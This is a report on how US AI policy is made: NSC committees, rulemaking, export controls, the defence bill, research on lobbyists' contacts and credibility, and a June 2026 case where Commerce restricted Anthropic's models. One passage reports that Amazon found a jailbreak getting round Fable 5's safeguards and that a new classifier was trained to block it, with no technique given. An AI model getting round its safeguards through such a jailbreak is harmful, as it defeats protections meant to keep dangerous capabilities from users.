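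The memorandum doesn't list the Commerce secretary as a council member or the deputy secretary as a regular attendee of the Deputies Committee, so the department takes part only when a chair invites it. This matters for AI because Commerce runs both export controls and CAISI. The director of national intelligence and the CIA director attend but don't vote. An official who thinks the minutes misstate a decision has three business days to object in writing.

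The written rules are a poor guide to how the White House has worked since 2025. Curlee (2026), who describes the change in *The Purge*, was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House removed her in April 2025, and she is strongly critical of the administration. She writes that new senior directors tried to restart interagency meetings in the first weeks, but the president's chief of staff suspended them, and regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed. The NSC's policy staff fell from 186 at the end of Biden's term to fewer than 50 by June 2025. Curlee adds that the Homeland Security Council, a parallel body under Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, became more effective than the NSC and took on some cyber policy.

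An unnamed official approvingly described a similar process in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave*. The official said the president decided what he wanted and staff carried it out, whereas earlier staffs had sent options up through the committees. Officials told the newspaper that cabinet members who got along didn't need the old bureaucracy. But the committees still exist, and a June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence computer systems created a new one, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs National Security Memorandum to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. A newcomer to the NSC would have to learn from other sources which committees still make decisions.

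### An agency rule or an export control

Most agency rules take a slower and more public route. Staff draft the text, and the agency's lawyers check that a statute allows it. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft and asks other departments for their views. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments, often for 60 days. It has to answer the important comments, send the final version back to OIRA and publish it. The process often takes more than a year.

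A public comment therefore arrives after the agency has made its basic choices. It can still change the rule if it gives the agency evidence it lacked or points out a legal weakness that could make the agency lose in court. Comments that only express support or opposition have very little effect.

Export control rules take effect faster because Congress exempted them from most of the usual public comment requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often puts a rule into force before taking comments. Other departments have more power over individual licences. When a company applies to sell a controlled chip abroad, State, Defense and Energy review the application, and an objection from one of them can escalate the case through a series of committees and eventually to the president.

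BIS can also skip the rule and write privately to one company to say that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader restriction. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Officials can therefore use one to act within a day.

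### The yearly defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than sixty years, so staffers look to it as a way to pass proposals that would fail as separate bills. Curlee notes that Congress used the act for fiscal year 2017 to cap the NSC's professional staff at 200, the only time it has legislated on the committee system.

The cycle usually begins early in the year, when the president sends a budget request and the House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings. Members send the committees their own requests. Each committee then amends and votes on a draft in a session called a markup, and its bill goes to the full chamber. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. In the Senate, leaders bundle many uncontroversial amendments into one package, and a single senator's objection can keep an item out. A small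 group of senior members and their staff then merge the two versions, mostly in private. Both chambers normally approve the result without changes, and the president signs it in December.

A congressional staffer would tell the think tank to draft its testing proposal as legislative text and bring it to the committees months before the markup. The staffer would also ask which committee has authority over the subject. Export controls, for example, belong to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the chair of either can often keep an export provision out of the defence act if they don't want the Armed Services Committees writing export law. The defence act also authorises programmes without funding them, so a testing requirement may achieve little unless the Appropriations Committees pay for it.

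A proposal that passes the Senate can still be dropped when House and Senate negotiators agree on a bill's final text. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, and the negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

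### The controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic through an is-informed letter, without using a process that involves committees or public comment.

Anthropic already had a difficult relationship with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". On 2 June the president signed the AI executive order, which set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

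Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got round Fable 5's safeguards. According to two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The sources said the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

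Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June, acting on the president's instructions, an unnamed US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, required a licence before any foreign person could use two of the company's models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The same official said that when Amodei called back to point out this effect, Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

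*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and the second lets BIS require a licence where military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain an item. The firm regards the use of both as new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

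Kessler confirmed to Congress that no interagency review took place. He neither confirmed nor denied Jassy's call, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said such assessments were CAISI's job.

The other agencies became involved once Anthropic tried to get the controls lifted. The company sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with CAISI, the NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, according to Axios' unnamed sources. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to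 use Mythos 5. He lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The US official told Axios that various agency heads, whom the official didn't name, gradually approved the changes. In effect, the departments reviewed the decision after Lutnick had made it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him who decides whether access can be restored, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies that Congress had written into the export control law.

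Lutnick attached conditions. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can bring the controls back if the company fails to do so.

The two sides disagree about much of this.

| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
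|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | The company failed to honour the executive order (unnamed officials) | The government explicitly approved the release (the company) |
| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking the company to withdraw the model (unnamed official) | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details (unnamed source) |
| Response to the request | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model (David Sacks, by name) | The company never refused to fix it (unnamed source) |
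| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities (unnamed officials) | Weaker models could do the same things (the company's published tests) |
| First attempts at a fix | CAISI and the NSA found them inadequate (unnamed official) | CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong (the company) |

The best-supported facts are those that a named person or a document confirms, such as the letter's terms, the lack of interagency review and the conditions for lifting the controls. Whether Amodei refused is much less certain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the version Sacks posted on X, but Sacks had clashed with Anthropic for months. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was minor, and officials who wanted immediate action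 could easily have taken that as a refusal.

More of the public evidence on the technical question supports Anthropic. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response did not seem to match the report's contents. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

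### What Anthropic's former officials could have known

Anthropic had plenty of people who knew how Washington works. It employed former NSC staff, and Chris Liddell had been on its board since February. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) reported that he had been Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, a job that is largely running the process by which departments agree on policy. Yet a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that "it's like they just speak in different languages."

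That remark comes from one side of the dispute. The source complained that Anthropic had done a poor job of talking to the administration and appreciating "the ideological differences". This is a complaint about communication and political understanding more than procedure, and someone who knows every NSC committee could still lack those skills.

There was also very little procedure to know about. No committee met where a friendly department could have objected, and Commerce published no draft that Anthropic's staff could have tried to amend. Experience with BIS's normal practice might even have misled them. A former BIS employee could reasonably have advised the company that remote access to a model fell outside export controls, because the bureau's published opinions supported that view. Congress was also still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that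 many legislators thought it still lacked that power.

Knowledge of the people in charge at the time would have been more useful. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple unnamed sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. Someone who had recently worked in this White House would probably have guessed that Anthropic should comply at once with a request under a "voluntary" order. Most of Anthropic's known former officials had served under Biden, and hiring them had irritated people in the Trump administration.

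Technical knowledge seems to have mattered most in getting the controls lifted. Axios credits Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, with being able to go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, took a larger part as the talks went on. She and other staff with government experience may have shortened the dispute, which took less than three weeks. But there has been only one such case, and most of the conversations are known only from unnamed sources, so nobody can say how it would have gone without them.

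### What people can learn without a post

A lot of knowledge about how policy is made is public. Anyone can read the NSC memorandum, the export regulations and the record of past defence bills. Lawyers outside government worked out the likely legal basis of the Anthropic letter within days, before Commerce had published anything. People who work in policy tell newcomers they can pick up much of the field's vocabulary by reading and listening. A junior job at a think tank lets newcomers practise writing for officials and find out which papers get used.

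Practitioners agree that this has limits. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI policy in the US government* says the necessary institutional knowledge includes which agencies do what, who the key staff are, how bills and rules get through, and what is politically possible at a given moment. Like the group's guide to the policy landscape, it says people can expect to learn much of this on the job, but it adds that some grounding beforehand helps them earn trust and avoid mistakes. It also argues that good ideas are often easier to find than people who can get the details right, handle disagreements between agencies and draft language that holds up.

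According to Curlee, someone managing Iran policy at the NSC needs to know how the CIA structures the legal document behind a covert operation, how the Pentagon selects targets and how the Treasury writes sanctions that will survive in court. Curlee thinks no manual contains this knowledge and that it takes 12 to 18 months on the job to acquire. Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the NSC's meetings and paperwork from 2011 to 2013, believes nothing gives a Foreign Service officer a better view of the interagency process than a detail to the NSC, meaning a temporary posting from their home department. Such details have become very scarce.

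Some of this knowledge probably requires a government post. Outsiders see the final text of a policy but rarely the drafts, the objections that other departments raised or the reasons an official gave way. In national security, many of those records are classified. The people who know what happened can explain it in general terms, but that is a poor substitute for having a paper rejected and finding out why.

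Still, all of this evidence is testimony from people who have reasons to value experience like their own. Curlee and Adams-Smith both want the White House to rebuild the NSC staff, and 80,000 Hours encourages suitable readers to take government jobs. Economists have compared the value of lobbyists' contacts with the value of their expertise, but nobody seems to have tested whether former insiders write more workable proposals than well-read outsiders. Curlee's figure of 12 to 18 months is one experienced official's informed estimate for an unusually demanding kind of work.

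### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Knowledge of the basic structure lasts longest. The NSC's committee levels date from 1989, and every president since has kept them, at least on paper. The defence bill goes through much the same stages each year, so a staffer who left Congress five years ago could still explain when to submit an amendment.

Knowledge of who decides what can quickly become useless. On 22 January 2025 the White House told 160 National Security Council (NSC) staff on loan from other agencies to clear their desks. Curlee reports that departments then couldn't identify or reach their counterparts at the White House. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reports that the White House began hiring for the NSC again later that year. Anyone who had learned the smaller system then had to learn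 another one.

AI policy changes particularly fast. In June 2026, Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, was now pushing the agenda of Sacks and Krishnan inside the White House. Lutnick had returned to favour because of the Anthropic letter, and Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were in conflict over how involved the Treasury should be. A lobbyist relying on a list of contacts from the spring would have called some of the wrong people. 80,000 Hours warns that advice about particular agencies and jobs, including its own, goes out of date quickly.

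NSC details last one or two years. If Curlee's estimate is right, someone on a one-year detail leaves before fully learning the job, and someone who stays for two years has six months to a year of being fully effective. Most of the benefit then comes in later jobs, when some of the people and offices they learned about will have changed.

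## Contacts and how long they keep their value

Nearly all estimates of what contacts are worth come from lobbying, because US law requires lobbying firms to disclose who worked for each client and how much the client paid.

### What a contact does

The simplest benefit of knowing someone in government is that they return your call. Congressional offices hear from far more people than they can meet, so staff have to guess who is worth their time. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes a 2006 speech in which John Boehner, later Speaker of the House, said that many lobbyists were "for all practical purposes, complete mysteries to us". He argued that members couldn't tell the honest ones from the rest without long-standing relationships.

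Trust also makes an explanation more persuasive. Suppose a company's representative calls an export-control official to say that a draft rule would accidentally stop the company's foreign engineers from using a model. The official can't easily check this, but if the caller is a former colleague who never exaggerated, the official may take the point to the agency's lawyers that afternoon.

Contacts also lead to jobs and can give early notice of rules that an agency is drafting. *The Limits of the Revolving Door* (Dwidar and Thomas, 2024) reports that agencies invite only selected outsiders to private conversations before they publish a draft rule. Someone who hears from a contact that an office has started drafting can send evidence while it is still useful.

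### When a senator leaves office

Former congressional staff bring in more money as lobbyists than people who never worked in government. This could be because of their contacts, their greater knowledge of policy and procedure, or both. Lobbyists themselves tend to credit their knowledge.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from the value of expertise by examining what happened to lobbyists' revenue when a senator they had worked for left office. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law or committee procedure, but the former senator can no longer vote or amend bills, so the contact loses most of its value. Any sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue should therefore reflect the lost contact.

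Revenue fell by 24% on average. *The Power of K Street*, an earlier article on the same research, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, which implies revenue of roughly $740,000 a year before the drop. This is what clients paid, and the lobbyist's own salary would be lower. The drop came in the first six months, and revenue recovered only a little over the next few years. Some of the lobbyists left the industry.

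Staff members' revenue dropped abruptly when their senator left. If it fell only because weaker staff work for senators whose careers are already fading, we would expect a gradual decline instead. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a blog post that quotes an early version of the study, notes that the drop also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures. Losses were larger when the departing politician was more senior, and larger for senators than for members of the House.

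A former aide's knowledge of how a particular senator thinks becomes useless at the same time as the contact, so the 24% estimate includes the value of both. It covers only one contact, though probably the most important one, and these lobbyists still had others.

### Following people or following subjects

Bertrand and colleagues asked whether lobbyists organise their work around people or subjects. They used records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 and counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, too little to buy much influence, so they treated donations as a sign of an existing relationship. The measure is rough and picked up only about 40% of the pairs of lobbyists and former bosses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had identified.

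Their test relied on politicians changing committees. When a member moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who mainly sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who mainly sells access to that member should start working on defence. Connected lobbyists did tend to follow the politician, taking up between 17% and 77% more of the member's new subjects than the average, depending on the statistical controls. This pattern did not appear when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to different parties.

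Expertise did matter to politicians, though. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists, which suggests that politicians are more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject.

Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. Lobbying work cost 8–10% more if the team included someone connected to a relevant politician, and 3–5% more if it included a relevant specialist. Bertrand and colleagues put the value of a connection at more than $116,000 a year. When they estimated what each lobbyist added, the premium for specialists disappeared, but people who had worked in the White House still brought in 12–15% more. Specialists didn't gain when their subject became more popular, because generalists took the extra work.

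This result is weaker evidence against the value of expertise than it looks. The study counted people as specialists if they did at least a quarter of their work, by value, on one subject every year. A lobbyist who worked only on defence would qualify even if they didn't know how a missile works. Prices also reflect scarcity. A client can get technical advice from a university or its own engineering department, but it can't easily find someone else a particular senator trusts.

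### Former colleagues

Most people who work in government get to know their colleagues but never become close to a senator. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of a working paper, counts each lobbyist's former congressional office colleagues who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year as a lobbyist. A lobbyist with 128 such colleagues could expect to bring in $155,000 more that year than one with 70, or about $2,700 per extra colleague. McCrain's journal article, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason former staff are worth more than other lobbyists.

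This is less convincing than the evidence on departing senators. McCrain controlled for job title and chamber, but staff who know more colleagues may also be more sociable or ambitious, and so might have done well anyway. The finding is still encouraging for junior staff, because it suggests clients value friendships between aides as well as access to members.

### Contacts in the executive branch

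Many AI policy jobs are in agencies, and there is much less research on contacts there. Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, studied the opposite move, from lobbying firms into government, which gives the old firm a contact inside. They found 815 lobbyists who made this move between 2001 and 2020, and compared firms that gained a contact with similar firms that didn't. Revenue at the firms that gained one rose by about 36%, or $320,000 a year. Existing clients paid more, while the number of clients hardly changed.

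A friend in Congress was worth more than a friend in an agency, but both benefits shrank over time. The table gives the estimated rise in the firm's revenue, adjusted for the firm's size.

| Half-year | Friend in a congressional office | Friend in an executive agency |
|---|---|---|
| When the lobbyist enters government | 43% | 25% |
| Second | 40% | 25% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Fourth | 21% | −10% |
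| Fifth | 19% | 4% |

Only the first-year figures are clearly different from zero, and the ones for agencies only barely so because they rest on 48 cases. The later decline is still interesting because these lobbyists stayed in government for three and a half years on average, so many were probably still there when the benefit faded. Egerod and McCrain could not readily explain the decline. They suggest that a friend in an agency is worth less because agencies are so large that one official has limited influence.

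The agency figure may also depend on timing. In a separate test, Egerod and McCrain looked at 35 lobbyists who joined the Trump administration in early 2017 and found that revenue at the lobbyists' former firms rose by about 36%. Contacts inside the administration may be especially useful just after a change of president, when few outsiders know who is in charge of what.

Of the 815 lobbyists who went into government, 289 later returned to lobbying. In their first year back, those returning from Congress brought in an average of $52,000 more than before they left, while those returning from agencies brought in $110,000 less. Egerod and McCrain treat these averages as only suggestive, but they are a reason to be cautious about expecting time in an agency to increase lobbying revenue.

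Dwidar and Thomas looked at policy instead of revenue. They collected 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Groups that employed former agency officials got no more of their wording into final rules than other groups did. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, since only 49 of its 749 lobbyists had worked for an agency. It also couldn't detect influence before a proposed rule came out, which is when Dwidar and Thomas think former officials may help most.

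Few people who leave agencies become lobbyists. Bolton and McCrain, in *A foot out the door*, followed more than 15,000 political appointees and senior career officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. Of those who left, 692 became registered lobbyists, or about 6.5%. The share reached 19% at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements. Former appointees and people who had worked close to the president were more likely than others to become lobbyists. Studies of lobbyists' revenue therefore cover people whose contacts someone was willing to pay for, and probably overstate how much the average official could earn from their contacts.

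### What carries over to AI policy

These studies measure what clients pay, and clients may pay for reassurance as well as results. A firm that can charge its existing clients more because a former colleague now works in Congress hasn't necessarily gotten them better results. The revenue figures are at best an indirect sign that contacts help someone improve AI policy.

The studies that estimate the monetary value of contacts mostly cover lobbyists who work for several clients. The former officials at AI companies work for one employer, and some of them don't lobby at all. Their contacts may still matter, but nobody has measured how much.

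Knowing a staffer helps a think tank researcher find out which question the office needs answered that month and get an honest opinion of a draft before publication. If the staffer leaves, the researcher can send the same paper to the successor, and a good publication record serves as an introduction. The researcher probably loses much less from one contact leaving than the 24% that lobbyists lost.

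The finding that politicians listen to specialists from the other party is more encouraging for researchers, because it concerns whom politicians deal with rather than what clients pay. Technical knowledge may also be worth more in AI policy than it was in lobbying before 2008. Few people in government can judge what a model can do, which helps explain why Anthropic's engineers mattered so much in the June 2026 talks.

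### How contacts lose their value

Former officials' contacts lose value when those contacts leave office. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, found the same pattern in American state legislatures, using lists of lobbyists from 1949 to 2009. Former legislators usually had more clients than other lobbyists. Their advantage grew in most states over the period, but more slowly where more legislators were being replaced. Strickland counted clients because few states publish lobbyists' earnings. Other differences between states could explain part of the pattern.

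How quickly contacts lose their value depends on where they work. Bolton and McCrain report that only half of congressional staff stay for more than two years, while more than half of executive branch employees serve for over 13. Someone who leaves a congressional office may find after a few years that most of their former colleagues have left too. A former civil servant's colleagues are much more likely to still be at the agency. An agency contact may therefore stay useful to a lobbying firm for much longer, even if they are worth less at first.

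Long government careers make contacts last only if the government keeps its career staff in place. An official who had spent three years getting to know Biden's AI hires and the staff of the National Security Council would have lost much of that network within months of the 2025 dismissals.

The value of contacts also depends on which party is in power. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with Republican ties brought in up to 30% more than those with Democratic ties in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans also controlled Congress. The gap shrank when Democrats gained power. Congress's hiring of lobbyists follows the same cycle. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 125 lobbyists who moved into jobs in Congress in 2025, when Republicans had just taken control of both chambers and the White House. Of these, 91 were Republicans and 31 were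 Democrats.

Many people can depend on the same politician. *Top "revolving door" offices lean Democratic* (Mynatt 2024, LegiStorm) reported that 102 former staff of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had become lobbyists. If Schumer left office, all those still lobbying would lose their best-known contact at once. They would also be competing with one another for clients while offering much the same remaining contacts.

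Junior officials' contacts, by contrast, may become more valuable. A 25-year-old aide mostly knows other aides, who can't do much to help yet. Ten years later, one may run a committee's staff and another may head an office at the Commerce Department. No study measures this growth. McCrain's counts begin when someone becomes a lobbyist and include only colleagues who still work in Congress. A friend who left Congress to test models at CAISI would drop out of those counts but could be much more useful to an AI researcher than before.

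This growth is hard to plan for, because nobody knows at 25 which colleagues will rise. It also depends on staying in contact. Bertrand and colleagues suspected that some lobbyists had lost touch with their former bosses. Former officials who face a cooling-off period, during which the law stops them from lobbying their old office, may lose some of a contact's most valuable years.

### Hiring from both parties

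AI companies can protect themselves against these losses by employing people with contacts in both parties. In September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, OpenAI announced three new members of its policy team for work in the states. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, Jessica Schumer, who is Chuck Schumer's daughter and had been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, would run policy and partnerships in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, would do the same in the Southeast. The third, Thomas MacLellan, had spent more than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy.

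The choice of regions makes sense because each of the first two would deal with states where their own party tends to be stronger. OpenAI wants large states to pass similar AI laws, which would act as a national standard while Congress fails to agree on one. For that purpose, knowing a governor's staff or a state committee chair may be more useful than knowing a U.S. senator.

The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) linked the appointment to the possibility that Democrats would win the House, which would let them open investigations and issue subpoenas. Meta prepared for either result by giving $5 million each to two groups aligned with Democrats and two aligned with Republicans. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the election influenced these decisions, and OpenAI would have needed staff for the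 state campaigns whoever won.

Companies have also recruited from the Republican side when relations with the White House mattered. Anthropic added Chris Liddell to its board the same month the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. But Liddell had served in Trump's first term, and four months after he joined, the company still struggled to make itself understood by second-term officials.

Dan Driscoll's contacts were much more recent when he joined OpenAI, but after his clashes with the defence secretary he probably has more friends in the Army than in the secretary's office. The value of a recent official's contacts depends on both when and how the official left.

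New hires don't have to come straight from government. Schumer came to OpenAI from Amazon and Harvill-Childs from Meta, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google that spring. People in lobbying and policy jobs talk to officials regularly, so they keep up old contacts and make new ones.

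Hiring from both parties is expensive because, at any time, some of the employees know mainly politicians who are out of power. OpenAI and Meta can afford that, but a think tank of ten people probably can't. An individual can get some of the same protection by making friends with career officials and with committee staff from both parties, who often negotiate with each other over the same bill.

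## Credibility, party labels and changes of administration

Contacts help a former official with people they already know, but a government record can also persuade strangers, such as a newly hired Senate aide or a newspaper reader who sees "former National Security Council official" after a name. The same title can put strangers off, because it may reveal which president the official worked for.

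### What different audiences make of a record

Most people can't check a claim about how a foreign army might use AI, so they look at who is making it. A record of government service helps them judge that person's credibility. Someone with a clearance has passed an investigation of their honesty, finances and foreign ties. Someone who ran an export-control office had to deal with the results of their decisions and probably learned which ideas fail in practice. An intelligence officer has read reports that outsiders never see.

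A security clearance or a responsible government post doesn't prove that a person is right about AI. Clearance investigators check whether applicants can keep secrets, not how well they judge technology. People sometimes do responsible jobs badly, and secret knowledge goes out of date.

Officials can judge a person's service record most precisely. They know that a senior director at the NSC counts for more than an adviser in a small bureau, and they can phone one of the person's former colleagues. They also notice at once whether the job was a political appointment.

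Members of Congress and their aides want to know whether an idea would work once an agency had to carry it out, and a witness who has run a programme can tell them. At most hearings the majority party invites most of the witnesses and the minority invites one or two, so a former official often testifies as one side's expert. The other side may still listen, since the lobbying records suggest that politicians deal more readily with an opponent who knows the subject.

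Journalists value former officials because they know government offices from the inside and can speak more freely than people who still work there. An Associated Press story about White House influence over federal AI testing, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who withheld their names to protect current staff. The reporter found their records persuasive, but readers didn't know who they were and had to trust the reporter's judgement.

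AI researchers mostly judge people by technical work. Ten years in defence policy won't settle an argument about whether a test measures what its designers intended, and a former official who exaggerates what a model can do will quickly lose researchers' trust. An excellent research record may not be enough for the White House, as the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns found in April 2026.

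The public seldom knows what a particular office does, so it tends to react to the institution. In Gallup's 2025 annual poll, about six in ten Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with about one in ten for Congress. Opinions of civilian agencies also vary widely. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, roughly three-quarters of Americans had a favourable opinion of the National Park Service, but fewer than half had a favourable opinion of the Internal Revenue Service. A retired general therefore starts with much more public goodwill than a former congressional aide, although the aide may know far more about AI bills.

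Some people treat an intelligence career as a reason for distrust. When General Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files, told people never to trust the company.

### Experiments with generals' opinions

Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, ran a series of survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews in national samples. They asked people about proposed military interventions abroad and told some of them what senior military leaders thought. Hearing that the leaders opposed an intervention increased public opposition to it, while hearing that they favoured it increased support by a smaller amount.

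An earlier survey by the same three researchers indicates the size of the effect. They questioned 5,500 adults in the summer of 2012, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from CNAS, the think tank that published the work. Military opposition cut support for using force by 7 percentage points, and military endorsement added 3. Effects of that size could decide a question on which the public is closely divided, but they wouldn't win majority support for an unpopular policy.

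People may react more strongly when generals oppose military action than when they support it, because they expect support. If the same were true of AI, a former defence official who criticised a model's safeguards would persuade more people than one who vouched for them. A former official employed by the developer would find it even harder to reassure people.

Golby and colleagues also examined why the generals' opinions mattered. The opinions worked mainly by changing how legitimate people thought the mission was, and less by changing whether they thought it would succeed. People seem to have treated the officers' approval more as a sign that the action was proper than as an expert forecast. The evidence on this point is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomise what people heard but not what they concluded about legitimacy.

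These results apply only partly to a former official speaking about AI. The experiments dealt with senior military leaders as a group, and with a subject on which almost everyone accepts their expertise. A former Commerce Department official who warns about a language model comes from a less familiar institution and has a less obvious claim to expertise. Surveys also record people's answers moments after the message, whereas in a real debate people hear from the other side too.

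Party also matters. In the 2012 survey, the military's opinions influenced Republicans most. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) ran nine survey experiments on subjects including China's rise, climate change, international institutions and the use of force. On some issues, any expert message could shift opinion, even one from the other party's experts. On the most polarised issues, only messages with a party label had an effect.

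A former official's expertise should therefore count for more on AI questions that haven't yet divided the parties. Some questions still haven't. For instance, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote jointly to the Commerce secretary about the export controls on Anthropic's models. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change, a neutral-sounding title such as "former senior technical adviser" may become much less persuasive to the public.

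Former officials can damage their credibility by using it too freely. *Listening to the Generals* (2013) found that presidents have a strong incentive to seek generals' public support, and warned that Americans might come to see the military as "just another political interest group". It recommended that Congress hold more hearings where officers could give measured and qualified advice. That approach would also suit a former official who wants both parties to listen on AI. Opponents have less reason to dismiss a witness who explains the uncertainties under questioning than a former official who signs a campaign letter.

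### The changes at the top of CAISI

Inside an administration, a person's past associations can outweigh their qualifications. The recent history of CAISI includes an apparent example.

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created at President Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. That June the administration renamed the institute CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security.

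In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns to run CAISI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns after four days, and that many people attributed this to its hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the White House stepping in to remove him, and also mentions antipathy to Anthropic as part of the explanation.

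The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job, but they agree that the department chose him and then dropped him very quickly. The official gave no reason beyond the change of direction. The Anthropic explanation is plausible because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk only two months earlier. But officials apparently didn't object to everything Anthropic made, since Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA was using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time.

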